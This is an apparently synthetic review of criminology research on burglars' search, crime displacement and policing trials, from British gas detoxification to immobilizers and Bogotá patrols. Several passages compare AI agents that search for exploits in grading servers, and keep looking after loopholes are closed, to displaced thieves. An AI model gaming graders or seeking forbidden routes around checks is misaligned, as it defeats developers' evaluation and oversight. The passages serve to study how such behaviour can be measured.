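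According to The Psychologist, Nee and Meenaghan suggested that householders might confuse expert burglars, who rely on habit, by changing the usual internal layout of their homes. This should work only as long as burglars don't learn the new layout.

Simulations are much better at showing how people search for targets than whether they would choose to offend. The researchers told participants to commit a burglary, so participants didn't make that decision themselves, and they faced no risk of arrest. Similarly, a test that tells an AI agent to find a way into a system measures its ability to break in, but not its inclination to do so when nobody has asked.

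### What location records add

Police records, which don't depend on a burglar's memory or pride, show that most journeys to crime are short. Wiles and Costello (2000) analyzed recorded crime in Sheffield and found that the average distance between a burglar's home and the burgled house was 1.88 miles. For car theft, the average was 2.36 miles. These figures are slight overestimates, because offenders often set out from a friend's or girlfriend's house rather than the address in the police file.

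Wiles and Costello also interviewed 70 convicted burglars and car thieves. They concluded that most of the travel associated with crime had some other purpose and that offenders mainly used opportunities that arose during their normal routines. This conclusion depends heavily on the interviews, because distance alone doesn't show whether an offender was searching. A distance of two miles is consistent both with a man passing an open window on his way to see a friend and with a man searching his own neighborhood because he knew it and didn't want to carry a television far.

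Longer journeys don't show whether burglars searched for their targets either. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Suburb boundaries and residential burglars* found that 77 percent of Canberra's burglars left their home suburb, traveling an average of five kilometers to the target. Some may have been looking for better houses, while others may have worked or had friends there. Wright and Decker's 1994 study, which Addis cites, found a greater risk of burglary when offenders had few fixed demands on their time, such as a job. This could be because they had more time to search or because they wandered past more houses without searching.

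Cromwell and colleagues compared 300 burgled houses with 300 that had no recorded burglary. The burgled houses tended to be nearer schools, churches, stop signs and traffic lights. Corner houses made up 39 percent of the burgled group but only about 25 percent of all houses in the comparison. The researchers suggest that burglars notice these houses while they wait at a junction. That is plausible, but burglars who are already cruising for targets also stop at junctions.

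Better evidence of search comes from the timing of burglaries. Repeat victimization is another burglary of the same house, and a near repeat is a burglary close to an earlier one and soon after it. Johnson and Bowers looked for these patterns in a year of burglaries in Merseyside, north-west England, from April 1999. According to Addis, they found that burglaries clustered in space and time, most strongly within one to two months and 300 to 400 meters of an initial burglary.

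To test for clustering of this kind, researchers take every pair of burglaries and count the pairs that are close in both place and date. Suppose that 10 percent of pairs are close in place and 20 percent are close in date. If place and date were unrelated, about 2 percent of pairs would be close in both. A real figure of 4 percent would mean that burglaries tend to occur soon after others nearby.

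Criminologists offer two explanations for repeat burglaries. The "flag" account is that some houses are permanently attractive, for example because they have poor locks, so different burglars pick them independently. The "boost" account is that a burglary raises the later risk because the burglar has learned something useful about the house or the street. A permanently attractive neighborhood would have many burglaries all year round, so it wouldn't by itself produce an excess of pairs of nearby burglaries that are also close in date. The Merseyside pattern therefore favors some kind of boost. It doesn't prove that the same burglar came back, since he may have told his friends, or the residents of the street may all have been away on holiday.

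Johnson and Bowers explain the pattern with optimal foraging theory, which biologists developed to describe how animals look for food. A foraging animal tries to get the most food for the least time, effort and danger, so after finding berries on one bush it does well to try the bushes next to it. Similarly, a burglar who has just had an easy success knows the local escape routes and can guess what the neighbors own, so trying the houses next door takes less effort and danger than trying houses in an unfamiliar district.

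Interviews support the idea that burglars learn from success. In Hearnden and Magill's sample, 53 of the 82 men had returned to a house they had burgled before, and of the 38 who could estimate the gap, 21 had gone back within a month. Some returned for bulky items they had left behind, and others because they had watched deliveries or seen the boxes from new purchases put out with the rubbish. Only 18 of 80 had targeted a house they knew or believed someone else had burgled. The main reason for not doing so was distrust of second-hand information. These answers make it more likely that the same offenders commit many of the repeat burglaries, though the questions were about the same house and not the houses nearby.

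### Which signs of search are reliable

Distance from home is a poor sign that an offender was searching, because it doesn't separate special trips to find a target from ordinary ones. A detour from the offender's usual route would be better evidence, but police files rarely record that route. Distance walked at the scene can also mislead. In virtual reality, the experienced burglars walked less than the novices, so a short path may reflect an efficient search rather than no search.

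Carrying tools is more informative, although it shows readiness to burgle rather than the choice of a particular house. Addis describes Fox and Farrington's analysis of solved burglaries in Florida, in which most burglars of the organized type brought a tool and opportunistic ones generally didn't. Fox and Farrington built their types from features of the burglaries, so some of the contrast reflects how they sorted the cases. Not carrying a tool is much less informative. Ten of the 65 men whom Hearnden and Magill asked how they got in had found a door or window already open, and some others said they had become wary of walking around with a screwdriver because the police might stop them.

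The time someone spends looking would be close to a direct measure of search, but usually only the burglar knows how long he drove around. An alert opportunist spends no extra time looking. The delay between noticing a house and burgling it is a bad substitute for search time. Ramon, for example, had already found the large house and waited a week to burgle it because he needed accomplices.

A burglar's return to the same house soon after a success is good evidence that he learned from it, but he may be reusing a known opportunity rather than looking for a new one. A run of burglaries at similar houses nearby is better evidence of search, if one person committed them all. The similarity also has to be compared with how common such targets are. Thieves stole more than 63,000 cars in Los Angeles in 2003–04, and they took some models, such as the Honda Civic, far more often than others. Most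 of the difference came from how common each model was on the street, so a thief who stole many Civics may have been taking whatever cars he came across.

Some behavior makes little sense for an innocent visitor. Burglars in Cromwell's study rang the doorbell and asked for someone who didn't exist, or phoned the house and listened outside for whether the phone was still ringing. One man put on jogging clothes, took a letter from the mailbox, knocked and pretended to return it. These probes are strong evidence of intent to burgle, but they don't show how the burglar found the house. Ramon also checked that the place was empty, on his way home from the party.

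A burglar's behavior after a failed probe is more revealing. One who hears a voice behind the door and then tries several more houses is plainly searching. One who goes home may still be a searcher, as Bennett and Wright's interviews suggest, and may resume a few days later. Police records seldom capture either choice, because people rarely report a stranger who asked for someone who doesn't live there and then left.

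## What happened when opportunities for crime were removed

Natural experiments provide evidence about displacement without relying on what offenders say. A government or an industry takes a method away from many people on a known date, often for unrelated reasons, and researchers compare the total across all methods before and after. A lasting fall in the total suggests that many of those people depended on that one method.

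### Gas in British homes

One of the best-known cases involves suicide rather than crime. British homes used to run on coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill, and many people used it to end their lives. During the 1960s and 1970s, suppliers reduced the carbon monoxide and then switched to natural gas, which isn't toxic. They wanted cheaper fuel, and the switch didn't make anyone less unhappy.

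In Birmingham, gas suicides fell from 87 in 1962 to 12 in 1970. Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues (1976) noted in *Crime as Opportunity*, a study for Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, that the city's overall suicide rate fell by 45 percent between 1963 and 1969, nearly double the national fall. The overall rate in England and Wales fell by about 30 percent over the whole changeover to less toxic gas. Kreitman (1976) found in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71* that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas.

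Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, used suicide because it looks like a hard case for their argument. People generally attribute suicide to strong inner motives, and nearly everyone who lost access to poisonous gas still had other methods. If removing one method prevents even some of these deaths, removing an opportunity should work at least as well against crimes with weaker motives. The weak point in this argument is that a strong motive can be brief. Someone who survives a suicidal crisis may never try again, whereas a thief who wants money this week will probably still want it next week.

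There was also some sign of displacement. Kreitman found that suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly so in some groups. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, suggested that rising unemployment might explain the increase. Suicide by other methods had a correlation of 0.88 with unemployment between 1955 and 1980. If unemployment caused the increase, the new gas prevented more deaths than the totals indicate. But two series that both rise over the same years will correlate whether or not one causes the other, and Kreitman and Platt thought the link was complex and probably indirect.

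In Scotland and the Netherlands, the change of gas seemed to have less effect on the total number of suicides. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity: A Note on Domestic Gas Suicide in Britain and the Netherlands*, concluded that other methods had become more common at the same time, but not because of the change. They may be right, but they were defending their own thesis, and the totals are also consistent with the change having led people to use other methods.

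Death statistics also leave out failed attempts. *Crime as Opportunity* raises the possibility that some people tried another method and survived because hospitals were getting better at resuscitation. Going by the figures alone, these people would seem to have given up rather than switched methods.

### Helmets and stolen motorcycles

West Germany provided a similar test for an ordinary crime. It made helmets compulsory on faster motorcycles in January 1976 and on slower ones in July 1978, but didn't fine riders for breaking the rule until August 1980. In *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989) followed police records of motorcycle theft from 1972 to 1986. The rule didn't affect theft while there was no penalty. Once fines began, theft fell gradually, and by 1986 the number of thefts per registered motorcycle was less than 40 percent of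 the 1980 level. That was about 100,000 fewer thefts a year.

Thefts fell because someone who takes a motorcycle on impulse rarely has a helmet with him, and a rider without one soon attracts attention. All other kinds of theft together rose by 21 percent over the same six years, so greater honesty among Germans doesn't explain the fall. Helmet laws had also cut theft elsewhere. In London, motorcycle thefts fell from 5,280 to 3,997 in the year after a helmet law took effect in June 1973, and Dutch surveys showed a fall after a 1975 law.

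To look for displacement, Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott considered why people steal motorcycles. Some thieves want to sell or keep the motorcycle, and they can plan ahead and bring a helmet. Others want a joyride or a way home after the last bus, and their obvious alternatives are cars and bicycles. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000 between 1980 and 1986, much as they had before the fines. Bicycle thefts rose sharply in 1981 and 1982, by far more than displacement could explain, but by 1986 they were more than 50,000 below the 1980 level.

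The bicycle figures are the least reliable part of the study, because household insurance stopped covering bicycles around 1983 and owners then had less reason to report a theft. The researchers also decided in advance not to look at less similar crimes, such as robbing someone for the taxi fare. They argued that a person who takes a moped to get home is unlikely to start mugging people, which is a sensible assumption, but the study did not test it. Even so, it is hard to see how 100,000 thefts a year could have gone unnoticed.

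### Steering locks on every car or only on new ones

A steering lock holds the steering column in place once the driver takes out the key. From July 1961, West German law required a lock or similar device on all new cars and all but the slowest new motorcycles, and older vehicles of these kinds had to have one by the end of June 1962. In Britain, manufacturers agreed to fit locks only to new cars, and all new cars had them from January 1971.

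*Crime as Opportunity*, by Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, compared cars stolen in London in 1969 and 1973. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9 percent of thefts in the 1969 sample, but only 5.1 percent in 1973, when all cars of that age had locks. The study estimated that the risk of theft had fallen to about a third of its former level for new cars and had nearly doubled for older ones.

The researchers drew up to 40 cases from each of 23 police stations in both 1969 and 1973, so the sample's totals had to be about the same and don't show whether theft changed overall. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* nevertheless takes the totals, 917 cars from 1969 and 918 from 1973, to mean that theft didn't change. Recorded vehicle theft in London was some 80 percent higher in 1974 than in 1970, while other serious crime rose by 22 percent.

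The growing share of older cars among those stolen does not prove displacement either, because it would also have risen if thieves had stopped taking new cars and done nothing else. The near doubling of the risk to older cars is better evidence, although the general rise in crime may explain some of it. The researchers attributed only part of the increase to thieves who had switched from new cars.

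They contrasted London with West Germany, where thefts of all motor vehicles fell by 20 percent between 1960 and 1963. They reported a 62 percent fall in car theft, but this figure was wrong because the German police statistics included motorcycles in 1960 and not in 1963 (Webb 1994, *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*). Nobody knows how much car theft fell at first, because separate figures begin only in 1963, but the rate kept falling for years afterwards.

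Full coverage in Germany did not entirely prevent displacement. The locks worked badly on motorcycles, because handlebars give a thief more leverage than a steering wheel and he can lift the front wheel and push the machine away. The slowest mopeds weren't required to have a lock. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles made up 70 percent of German vehicle thefts. If young thieves had switched to them from cars, the helmet fines should have sent some thieves back to cars, but car theft did not rebound. Webb mentions a suggestion that protecting every car at once had destroyed a car-theft "culture" among juveniles, because skills die out when nobody can practice them or pass them on. A trained AI model wouldn't lose its skills this way, because closing a loophole doesn't change the model.

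The United States falls between the two. Manufacturers fitted locks only to new cars there too, but Americans replaced their cars faster. In 1974, cars with locks made up 58 percent of cars on the road and 45 percent of those stolen. That difference is weaker evidence that locks prevented theft than it appears, because poorer people tend to own older cars and park them in areas with more crime. The car theft rate nevertheless fell through the 1970s, while theft from cars increased greatly. In Britain, the car theft rate stabilized only after 1980.

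### Engine immobilizers

Thieves could force steering locks, and in the 1990s manufacturers added the electronic immobilizer, which keeps the engine from starting without the right key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. *The engine immobiliser* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40 percent, after accounting for thieves who switched to unprotected cars.

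Their 2013 working paper, *The Engine Immobilizer*, separates the two effects using Dutch records on 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. The device became standard in different models in different years, so they could distinguish its effect from national trends and from the age of the car. The paper reports that protected cars had a 72 percent lower theft rate, that theft of older cars rose by 26 percent, and that the net reduction was 46 percent. These figures are changes in the natural logarithm of the theft rate, which differ from percentages when the changes are large. Converted exactly, they are 51, 30 and 37 percent. The estimate for older cars is also imprecise, so displacement may have been much smaller or larger.

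The device worked best on cheap cars. On the same conversion, theft fell by about half for the two cheapest classes, by a little under 30 percent for mid-range cars, and by about 15 percent for executive cars, too small a fall to distinguish from chance. Joyriders tend to take cheap cars from the street, while professionals prefer cars they can sell. A review of 16 studies, *Reviewing the effectiveness of electronic vehicle immobilisation*, found a similar pattern. Fifteen indicated that the device reduced theft, and most of these showed larger reductions for cars that owners later got back, which suggests that temporary use fell more than theft for profit.

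A determined thief could still steal the key from a house or from a jacket in a restaurant, or haul the car away on a truck. After about ten years, thieves also learned to reprogram the car's electronics, but this took equipment and technical knowledge. Van Ours and Vollaard found no sign that thieves had turned to motorcycles instead, because motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995.

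*Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a Home Office study, compared seven countries. In five of them, half of all vehicles had immobilizers by about 2000. The United States and Canada reached that point by about 2006. In each country, vehicle theft fell by 34 to 46 percent over the next five years. Because the dates differed, it is less likely that theft fell after the spread of immobilizers by coincidence. However, in England and Wales and in Scotland, theft had been falling almost as fast in the five years before.

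Morgan and colleagues also found good reasons to doubt that immobilizers caused the whole fall in vehicle theft. Vehicle theft in England and Wales began to fall after 1993, when fewer than 5 percent of vehicles had an immobilizer. Theft of cars without security devices fell too, and burglary rose and fell at nearly the same time. They tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall to immobilizers. Other security measures may explain some of the earlier change. Farrell and Brown (2016), in *On the Origins of the Crime Drop*, connect it with better protection for some high-risk vehicles from the mid-1980s.

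The United States never required immobilizers. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that theft of vehicles with the device fell by 80 percent there relative to a matched group. This is strong evidence that immobilizers protect the cars that have them, but weaker evidence that they reduce total theft, because thieves switching to unprotected cars would also widen the difference between protected and unprotected cars.

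### Burglary-resistant homes in the Netherlands

Since January 1999, Dutch builders have had to use certified burglary-resistant windows, doors and locks to get a permit for a new home. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-In Security Reduce Crime?*, compared homes finished from 2001 onwards, when most new homes met the standard, with homes finished between 1993 and 2000. Their data came from national crime surveys and covered 9,784 households. Over two years, 2.15 percent of households in the older homes were burgled, against 1.61 percent in the newer homes. After adjusting for differences between households and neighborhoods, Vollaard and van Ours estimated a 26 percent reduction in burglary.

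Buyers rarely knew about the rule, so cautious people probably didn't choose the newer homes for their locks. However, the result depends on comparing homes built over a 13-year period. When Vollaard and van Ours looked only at homes finished within a few years of the change, the estimates were similar in size but much less certain.

When Vollaard and van Ours counted attempted burglaries as well as completed ones, they found no statistically significant reduction. The share of affected households was 4.32 percent in the older group and 4.12 percent in the newer one. By subtraction, about 2.2 percent of households in the older group and 2.5 percent in the newer one reported only an attempt. So the new doors mostly made attempts fail rather than deterring them, perhaps because burglars can't see how strong a door is until they try it. Counting only an AI agent's successful break-ins would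 likewise miss its failed attempts.

Burglars could also have moved to older homes nearby. Vollaard and van Ours examined more than 57,000 households in homes built before 2001 and found no clear increase in burglary when more new homes were nearby. Outside the cities, older homes near new ones had fewer burglaries, which would be a diffusion of benefits. Dutch developers usually build dozens of homes at once, so a burglar who failed at one new door would find the same door on the neighboring houses.

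The tests were too weak to show whether offenders switched to other crimes. Burglary fell by roughly 0.28 percentage points a year, while theft of bicycles near the newer homes rose by an estimated 0.33 points. That rise could easily be due to chance, but the data can't rule out that bicycle thefts replaced every prevented burglary. Such a switch is plausible because the rule didn't cover garages, where many people keep their bicycles.

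### Metal detectors at airports

Unlike joyriders, who can give up, people who hijack aircraft for a political cause still have a goal after their method is blocked. William Landes found in 1978 that there were far fewer hijackings after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

Walter Enders and Todd Sandler suspected that counting only hijackings was a mistake, because terrorists will switch to another kind of attack if one becomes harder. Their 1993 paper, *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly figures on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how the number of each kind of attack changed when a new policy began, taking into account earlier attacks of every kind. They found that after airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings and diplomatic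 incidents fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers hold hostages inside a building, increased.

Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, found that international agreements had no discernible impact on terrorism in either direction. The German helmet rule also made no difference to theft until riders had to pay fines.

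The evidence that attackers switched methods is only suggestive. Enders and Sandler counted attacks rather than following particular groups, so the kidnappers of the late 1970s may not have been people who would otherwise have hijacked a plane. Many other things also affected terrorism in those years, and there was no comparison group without metal detectors. A summary of a systematic review published by Public Safety Canada reports that the detectors reduced hijackings and may have displaced some attacks, but the review found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism measure. Even if some attackers switched, the detectors may have been worthwhile, since a kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of a full airliner.

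### When blocking worked

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Measure | Coverage | Nearest substitute | What happened to the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic gas, Britain | All homes, over several years | Other methods of suicide | Rose, perhaps partly for other reasons |
| Helmet fines, West Germany | Most motorcycles and mopeds | Cars and bicycles | Little sign of displacement |
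| Steering locks, West Germany | All cars within a year | Mopeds and motorcycles | Rose steeply over the next two decades |
| Steering locks, Britain | New cars | Older cars | Risk nearly doubled |
| Immobilizers, Netherlands | New cars | Older cars | Rose, by an uncertain amount |
| Building rules, Netherlands | New homes | Older homes and bicycles | No clear change |
| Metal detectors | Airports | Kidnappings and other attacks | Rose |

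How much a security device reduces crime depends partly on whether the targets it leaves unprotected would also give offenders what they want. German steering locks covered every car, but a teenager who wanted a ride could still find plenty of mopeds. British locks covered only some cars, so he could find an almost identical unprotected car further down the street. While many targets remain unprotected, displacement can cancel a device's benefit for years. Morgan and colleagues think this may have happened in Australia, where vehicle theft kept rising until 2001 although immobilizers had been spreading since about 1990. They also argue that how fast a device spreads matters almost as much as how well it works.

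The risk and effort of the substitute seem to explain more. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott concluded that displacement is most likely when another offence serves a similar purpose without much more risk or effort. A London joyrider in 1973 could meet that condition by stealing an older car, but not by stealing a car key from an occupied house. AI agents can retry with little effort, so fixing one flaw in a grading server may, like the British steering lock, shift the misbehavior to another target.

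Commitment is harder to measure, because researchers often infer it from the result. If they call a thief casual because he gave up when someone fitted a lock, the finding that locks stop casual thieves is circular. The figures on cheap and expensive cars partly avoid this problem, since they use the car's price instead of the thief's persistence. The distinction between recovered and unrecovered cars also partly avoids it, but it is imprecise. In London in the 1970s, owners eventually got back more than half of the cars that the police had classed as stolen rather than borrowed for a joyride.

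The few offenders who remain may also do more harm. Morgan and colleagues report that immobilizers deterred all but the most committed car thieves, some of whom turned to burglary and robbery to get the keys. A fall in the number of offences can therefore overstate the benefit of removing opportunities.

### What a lasting fall can't show

A fall in crime or suicide that lasts for years, without a matching rise elsewhere, is good evidence that many people didn't replace the blocked method. It doesn't show that they never looked for another one. The Dutch burglars who tried a strong door and failed were still looking, and some of the people who attempted suicide by another method and survived may have been too.

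Totals also don't show changes in who commits the offences. The typical motorcycle thief was in his late teens or early twenties, so many of those active in 1980 would have stopped by 1986 anyway. The fines may have reduced theft more by keeping younger boys from starting than by stopping existing thieves. Controlled policing trials can measure displacement to nearby streets more rigorously, but a count of offences still doesn't show what a particular person would have done.

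Suppose someone blocks a method used by 100 thieves, and 30 of them switch to another. Each thief may have had a 30 percent chance of switching, or 30 may have been determined to steal by any means while the other 70 were not. Both explanations fit the totals, but they lead to different results if someone blocks the second method too. If each remaining thief again has a 30 percent chance of switching, about 9 will be left, and about 3 after a third method is blocked. If the 30 are determined and can still find a way, all 30 will be left each time.

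The same question arises with repeated runs of one AI agent. After a developer closes a loophole, 30 percent of runs might end in a new exploit, either because the agent has a modest chance of looking for another one each time a loophole is closed, or because it searches persistently in some runs. Closing one loophole can't show which explanation is right. Although nobody could do this with the motorcycle thieves, a developer can close one loophole after another within each run and see whether the share of runs in which the agent keeps looking continues to shrink.

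## Controlled trials and reviews of displacement

In the natural experiments with gas, locks and immobilizers, researchers had to work out afterwards what would have happened without the change. A controlled trial makes this easier by leaving some places unprotected for comparison, and the best trials choose those places at random. Most trials that measured displacement tested hot-spots policing, which concentrates police on the few streets and corners where much of a city's crime happens.

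### How researchers measure displacement

Researchers usually compare three areas. The treated area gets extra police or another measure. The buffer is a ring of streets around it, where displaced crime seems most likely to turn up. The control area is similar but far enough away that the measure shouldn't affect it.

Bowers and Johnson, who also studied repeat burglaries in Merseyside, combined the three in a 2003 formula called the weighted displacement quotient:

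WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the treated area, the buffer and the control area, with 0 for the period before the measure began and 1 for the period after. The numerator is the change in the buffer relative to the control area, and the denominator is the same for the treated area.

Suppose crime in the treated area falls from 100 to 60 while the control area stays at 200. The denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.2. If crime in the buffer falls from 100 to 90, the numerator is −0.05 and the quotient is +0.25, a diffusion of benefits equal to a quarter of the gain in the treated area. If crime in the buffer rises to 110, the quotient is −0.25, and a quarter of the gain has been lost to displacement into the buffer. At −1, displacement cancels the whole gain.

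The control area can reverse the result. Suppose crimes there fall from 200 to 160 as part of a citywide decline. Without the measure, crimes in each of the other two areas should have fallen to 80. The treated area has 20 fewer than that, but the buffer, at 90, has 10 more. The quotient is −0.5, which indicates displacement even though crime in the buffer fell.

The formula is unreliable when counts are small. A count that averages 100 will often be ten higher or lower by chance, so one set of figures like these can't distinguish a quotient of +0.25 from one of −0.25. The formula is also misleading if offenders move to the control area. If the buffer stays at 100 crimes and ten crimes move to the control area, raising its count from 200 to 210, the quotient is about +0.11, which makes displacement look like a diffusion of benefits.

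### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention and found 102 that allowed some check for displacement or diffusion. These contained 574 observations, because many evaluations examined several offences or several kinds of displacement. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations and diffusion in 27 percent. Where crime moved, the increase was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

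These figures are hard to reconcile with the belief that blocked crime always moves elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence that benefits spread. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that the numbers are only a general guide. Random changes in crime near the protected places would also have produced about as many apparent cases of displacement as of diffusion.

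Reviews of hot-spots policing use stricter methods. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies published up to 2017, including 27 randomized trials. It is the newest edition of a review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social policy. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Researchers checked for displacement or diffusion in 46 tests, and overall the benefits were more likely to spread to nearby streets than crime was to move there.

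Braga and colleagues described the average reduction in crime as small. *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime* (2026) argues that the statistical measure they used was misleading for studies of places, and puts the reduction at 16 percent. In *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024) reviewed 59 tests of policing aimed at problems such as public drinking and vandalism, and again found that benefits spread to surrounding areas.

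Results vary a good deal between studies. In Philadelphia, foot patrols reduced violent street crime by 23 percent. Some crime moved nearby, but less than the patrols prevented. In Sacramento, crime also appeared to move to nearby blocks. In Buenos Aires, the government posted police at Jewish centers after a terrorist attack. Car theft on those blocks fell by 75 percent, with no sign of an increase one or two blocks away.

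### Why offenders stayed put in Jersey City

Most of these studies were designed to test whether crime fell in the treated area, and checked for displacement as a secondary question. David Weisburd led a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, that made displacement the main outcome. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, 2010) describes it as the first known attempt to do so.

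The researchers chose one area with a lot of drug dealing and violence and another with a lot of prostitution. Police worked intensively in both for six months, while observers recorded what they saw there and in the surrounding one or two blocks. After adjusting for citywide trends, the researchers found that prostitution fell by 45 percent in the prostitution area and drug crime fell by 58 percent in the drug area. Both problems also declined in the surrounding blocks.

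The researchers both interviewed people who had been arrested and did fieldwork on the streets to find out why offenders hadn't moved. Drug dealers said selling on somebody else's turf was dangerous. Women who sold sex said they knew the regular customers and their cars in their own area, and would have had to start again among strangers elsewhere. Moving a few blocks took little physical effort, but it meant giving up customers, local knowledge and some safety.

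The interviews probably missed some people who did move. Police were concentrating on the old locations, so anyone who left was less likely to be arrested and interviewed. The study also compared only two sites, and police were not randomly assigned to them. The researchers had planned to include a burglary hot spot, but dropped it because the police hadn't done enough there. The published article, *Does crime just move around the corner* (2006), accordingly limits its conclusion to markets for drugs and prostitution, where, unlike in burglary, moving can mean losing regular customers.

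### Property crime and violence in Bogotá

A much larger experiment poses the most serious challenge to the reviews. In 2016, Bogotá nearly doubled police patrols on 756 of 1,919 streets with crime problems, where a street is the stretch between two intersections. For eight months, those streets got about 77 more minutes of patrol a day than the comparison streets, which got about 92. The city also targeted 201 of the 1,919 streets for better lighting and rubbish collection, including 75 that were assigned extra patrols.

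In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) chose the streets for each measure at random. They then used police records to compare crime on the treated streets, on streets within 250 meters, and on streets farther away. Earlier studies of hot-spots policing had mostly covered only the nearest 100 to 150 meters.

By their best estimate, the two measures together prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets but added more than 900 on nearby streets. The increase on each nearby street was tiny, but there were tens of thousands of them. The table shows the net effect on crimes reported to the police over the eight months.

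| Type of crime | Estimated net change | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Property crime | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Violent crime | −177 | −786 to +250 |
| Homicide and sexual assault | −60 | −159 to +43 |

All four intervals include zero, so none of these changes is certain. The evidence that property crime and violence responded differently is somewhat stronger. If the measures had affected both in the same way, a difference this large would have arisen by chance about 7 percent of the time. A large reduction in total crime is also unlikely, because the intervals allow for a fall of at most 2 or 3 percent.

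The estimate for property crime can't be taken literally as displacement. Multiplying the estimated effect per street by the number of streets gives about 40 property crimes prevented on the treated streets and roughly 1,000 extra ones nearby. Displacement could explain that increase only if thieves stole far more after they moved. Otherwise, either the patrols prevented many more thefts than the estimate suggests, or much of the increase nearby is noise. The result also depends on how researchers model the effect on nearby streets. When Blattman and colleagues used the number of treated streets nearby, instead of whether there were any, the apparent displacement from policing disappeared.

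Even so, their criticism of the earlier research has merit. The median study of hot-spots policing had fewer than 30 treated places, too few to detect small changes in the surrounding streets. Yet of 13 estimates in an earlier edition of the Campbell review, eight had p-values below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a thousand times. Blattman and colleagues never got such precise results with almost 2,000 streets, and they suspect that many smaller studies understated their uncertainty. But they don't claim to have shown the opposite. The margin of error around their own estimate of the effect on nearby streets barely includes the average benefit found in the earlier studies.

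Displacement may also depend on the kind of policing. The extra patrols in Bogotá didn't lead to more arrests, so any thief they discouraged was still free to steal elsewhere. In a trial where police arrest many offenders, fewer are left to move elsewhere. The monitor in the search model worked more like an arrest, because it ended the run.

### Whether a steady motive makes crime move

Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a lasting motive, such as theft for money, are more likely to move than crimes of passion. Two men about to fight outside a bar, for example, may have calmed down by the time the police leave. The mayor's office in Bogotá estimated that 81 percent of the city's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights, and only 5 percent from violent robberies.

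Some other studies fit this explanation. In Mexico, drug trafficking moved to neighboring municipalities when enforcement increased. In India, drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints, probably because they still had to get home. During a police operation in Newark, New Jersey, overall violence fell in the surrounding streets and at times when the extra police weren't working, but robbery appeared to move to those streets and times. When another trial in Bogotá publicized the number of arrests at particular places, reports of crimes with a lasting motive fell there, but reports of crimes of passion didn't. Thieves who avoid one street because of the risk could choose another for the same reason.

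Other results don't fit. The car thieves in Buenos Aires presumably wanted money or a car, yet theft didn't rise on the next blocks. In Medellín, Colombia, extra patrols reduced car theft on the treated streets, and it fell nearby too. In Camden, New Jersey, researchers using the weighted displacement quotient found that vehicle crime moved but burglary also fell in the surrounding blocks, although both are usually crimes of gain.

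Jersey City is the most useful exception, because few motives are steadier than a drug dealer's need for income. The dealers stayed because a new corner would have been a poor substitute for the old one. A phone thief in Bogotá loses much less by moving, since the next busy street has plenty of phones and he doesn't need anyone there to know him. A steady motive therefore seems to make displacement more likely mainly when a good alternative is available. After steering locks were introduced in Britain, for example, some thieves switched to older cars.

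An AI agent working toward a high score is more like the thief than the dealer in that it normally keeps the same goal throughout a run and needs no customers or turf to try another route. However, the agent may pursue that goal by going back to honest work rather than searching for forbidden means. The trials don't measure this alternative for thieves.

### What these trials miss

A buffer of one or two blocks is too small to detect displacement by an offender with a car. Even the 250-meter zone in Bogotá would miss a thief who crossed the city to a richer district, and Blattman and colleagues say that some crime undoubtedly moved in ways they couldn't measure. If it moved to their comparison streets, the treatment would look more effective than it was. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies covering areas larger than hot spots, partly addresses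 this concern because it found that displacement was not common. But none of those studies was a randomized trial, and only 20 reported enough data for a combined estimate.

Most trials also measure only whether the same offence moves to a new place. If a woman in Jersey City had stopped working on the street and begun meeting customers by phone appointment, the observers would have recorded a success. A burglar who turned to credit card fraud would disappear from the burglary figures. A few trials tested for some of these other changes. When police in St. Louis cracked down on gun violence, researchers looked for a rise in assaults without guns and for a shift to hours when the extra patrols weren't working, and found neither. But an offender could change many things besides the weapon, and researchers have to guess the substitute before they can count it.

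Offenders may also wait for enforcement to end. During a three-month police initiative in Washington, D.C., residents' calls about robbery fell in the target areas and rose in the comparison areas. After it ended, calls in the target areas were higher than before the initiative began, while those in the comparison areas were lower. If robbers had been waiting for the police to leave, ending data collection when the patrols ended would have made a temporary drop look lasting. Many of Bennett and Wright's burglars said they would try again within days or weeks, so they could easily have behaved this way. Learning to get around a security measure can take much longer. Thieves needed about ten years to get around electronic immobilizers.

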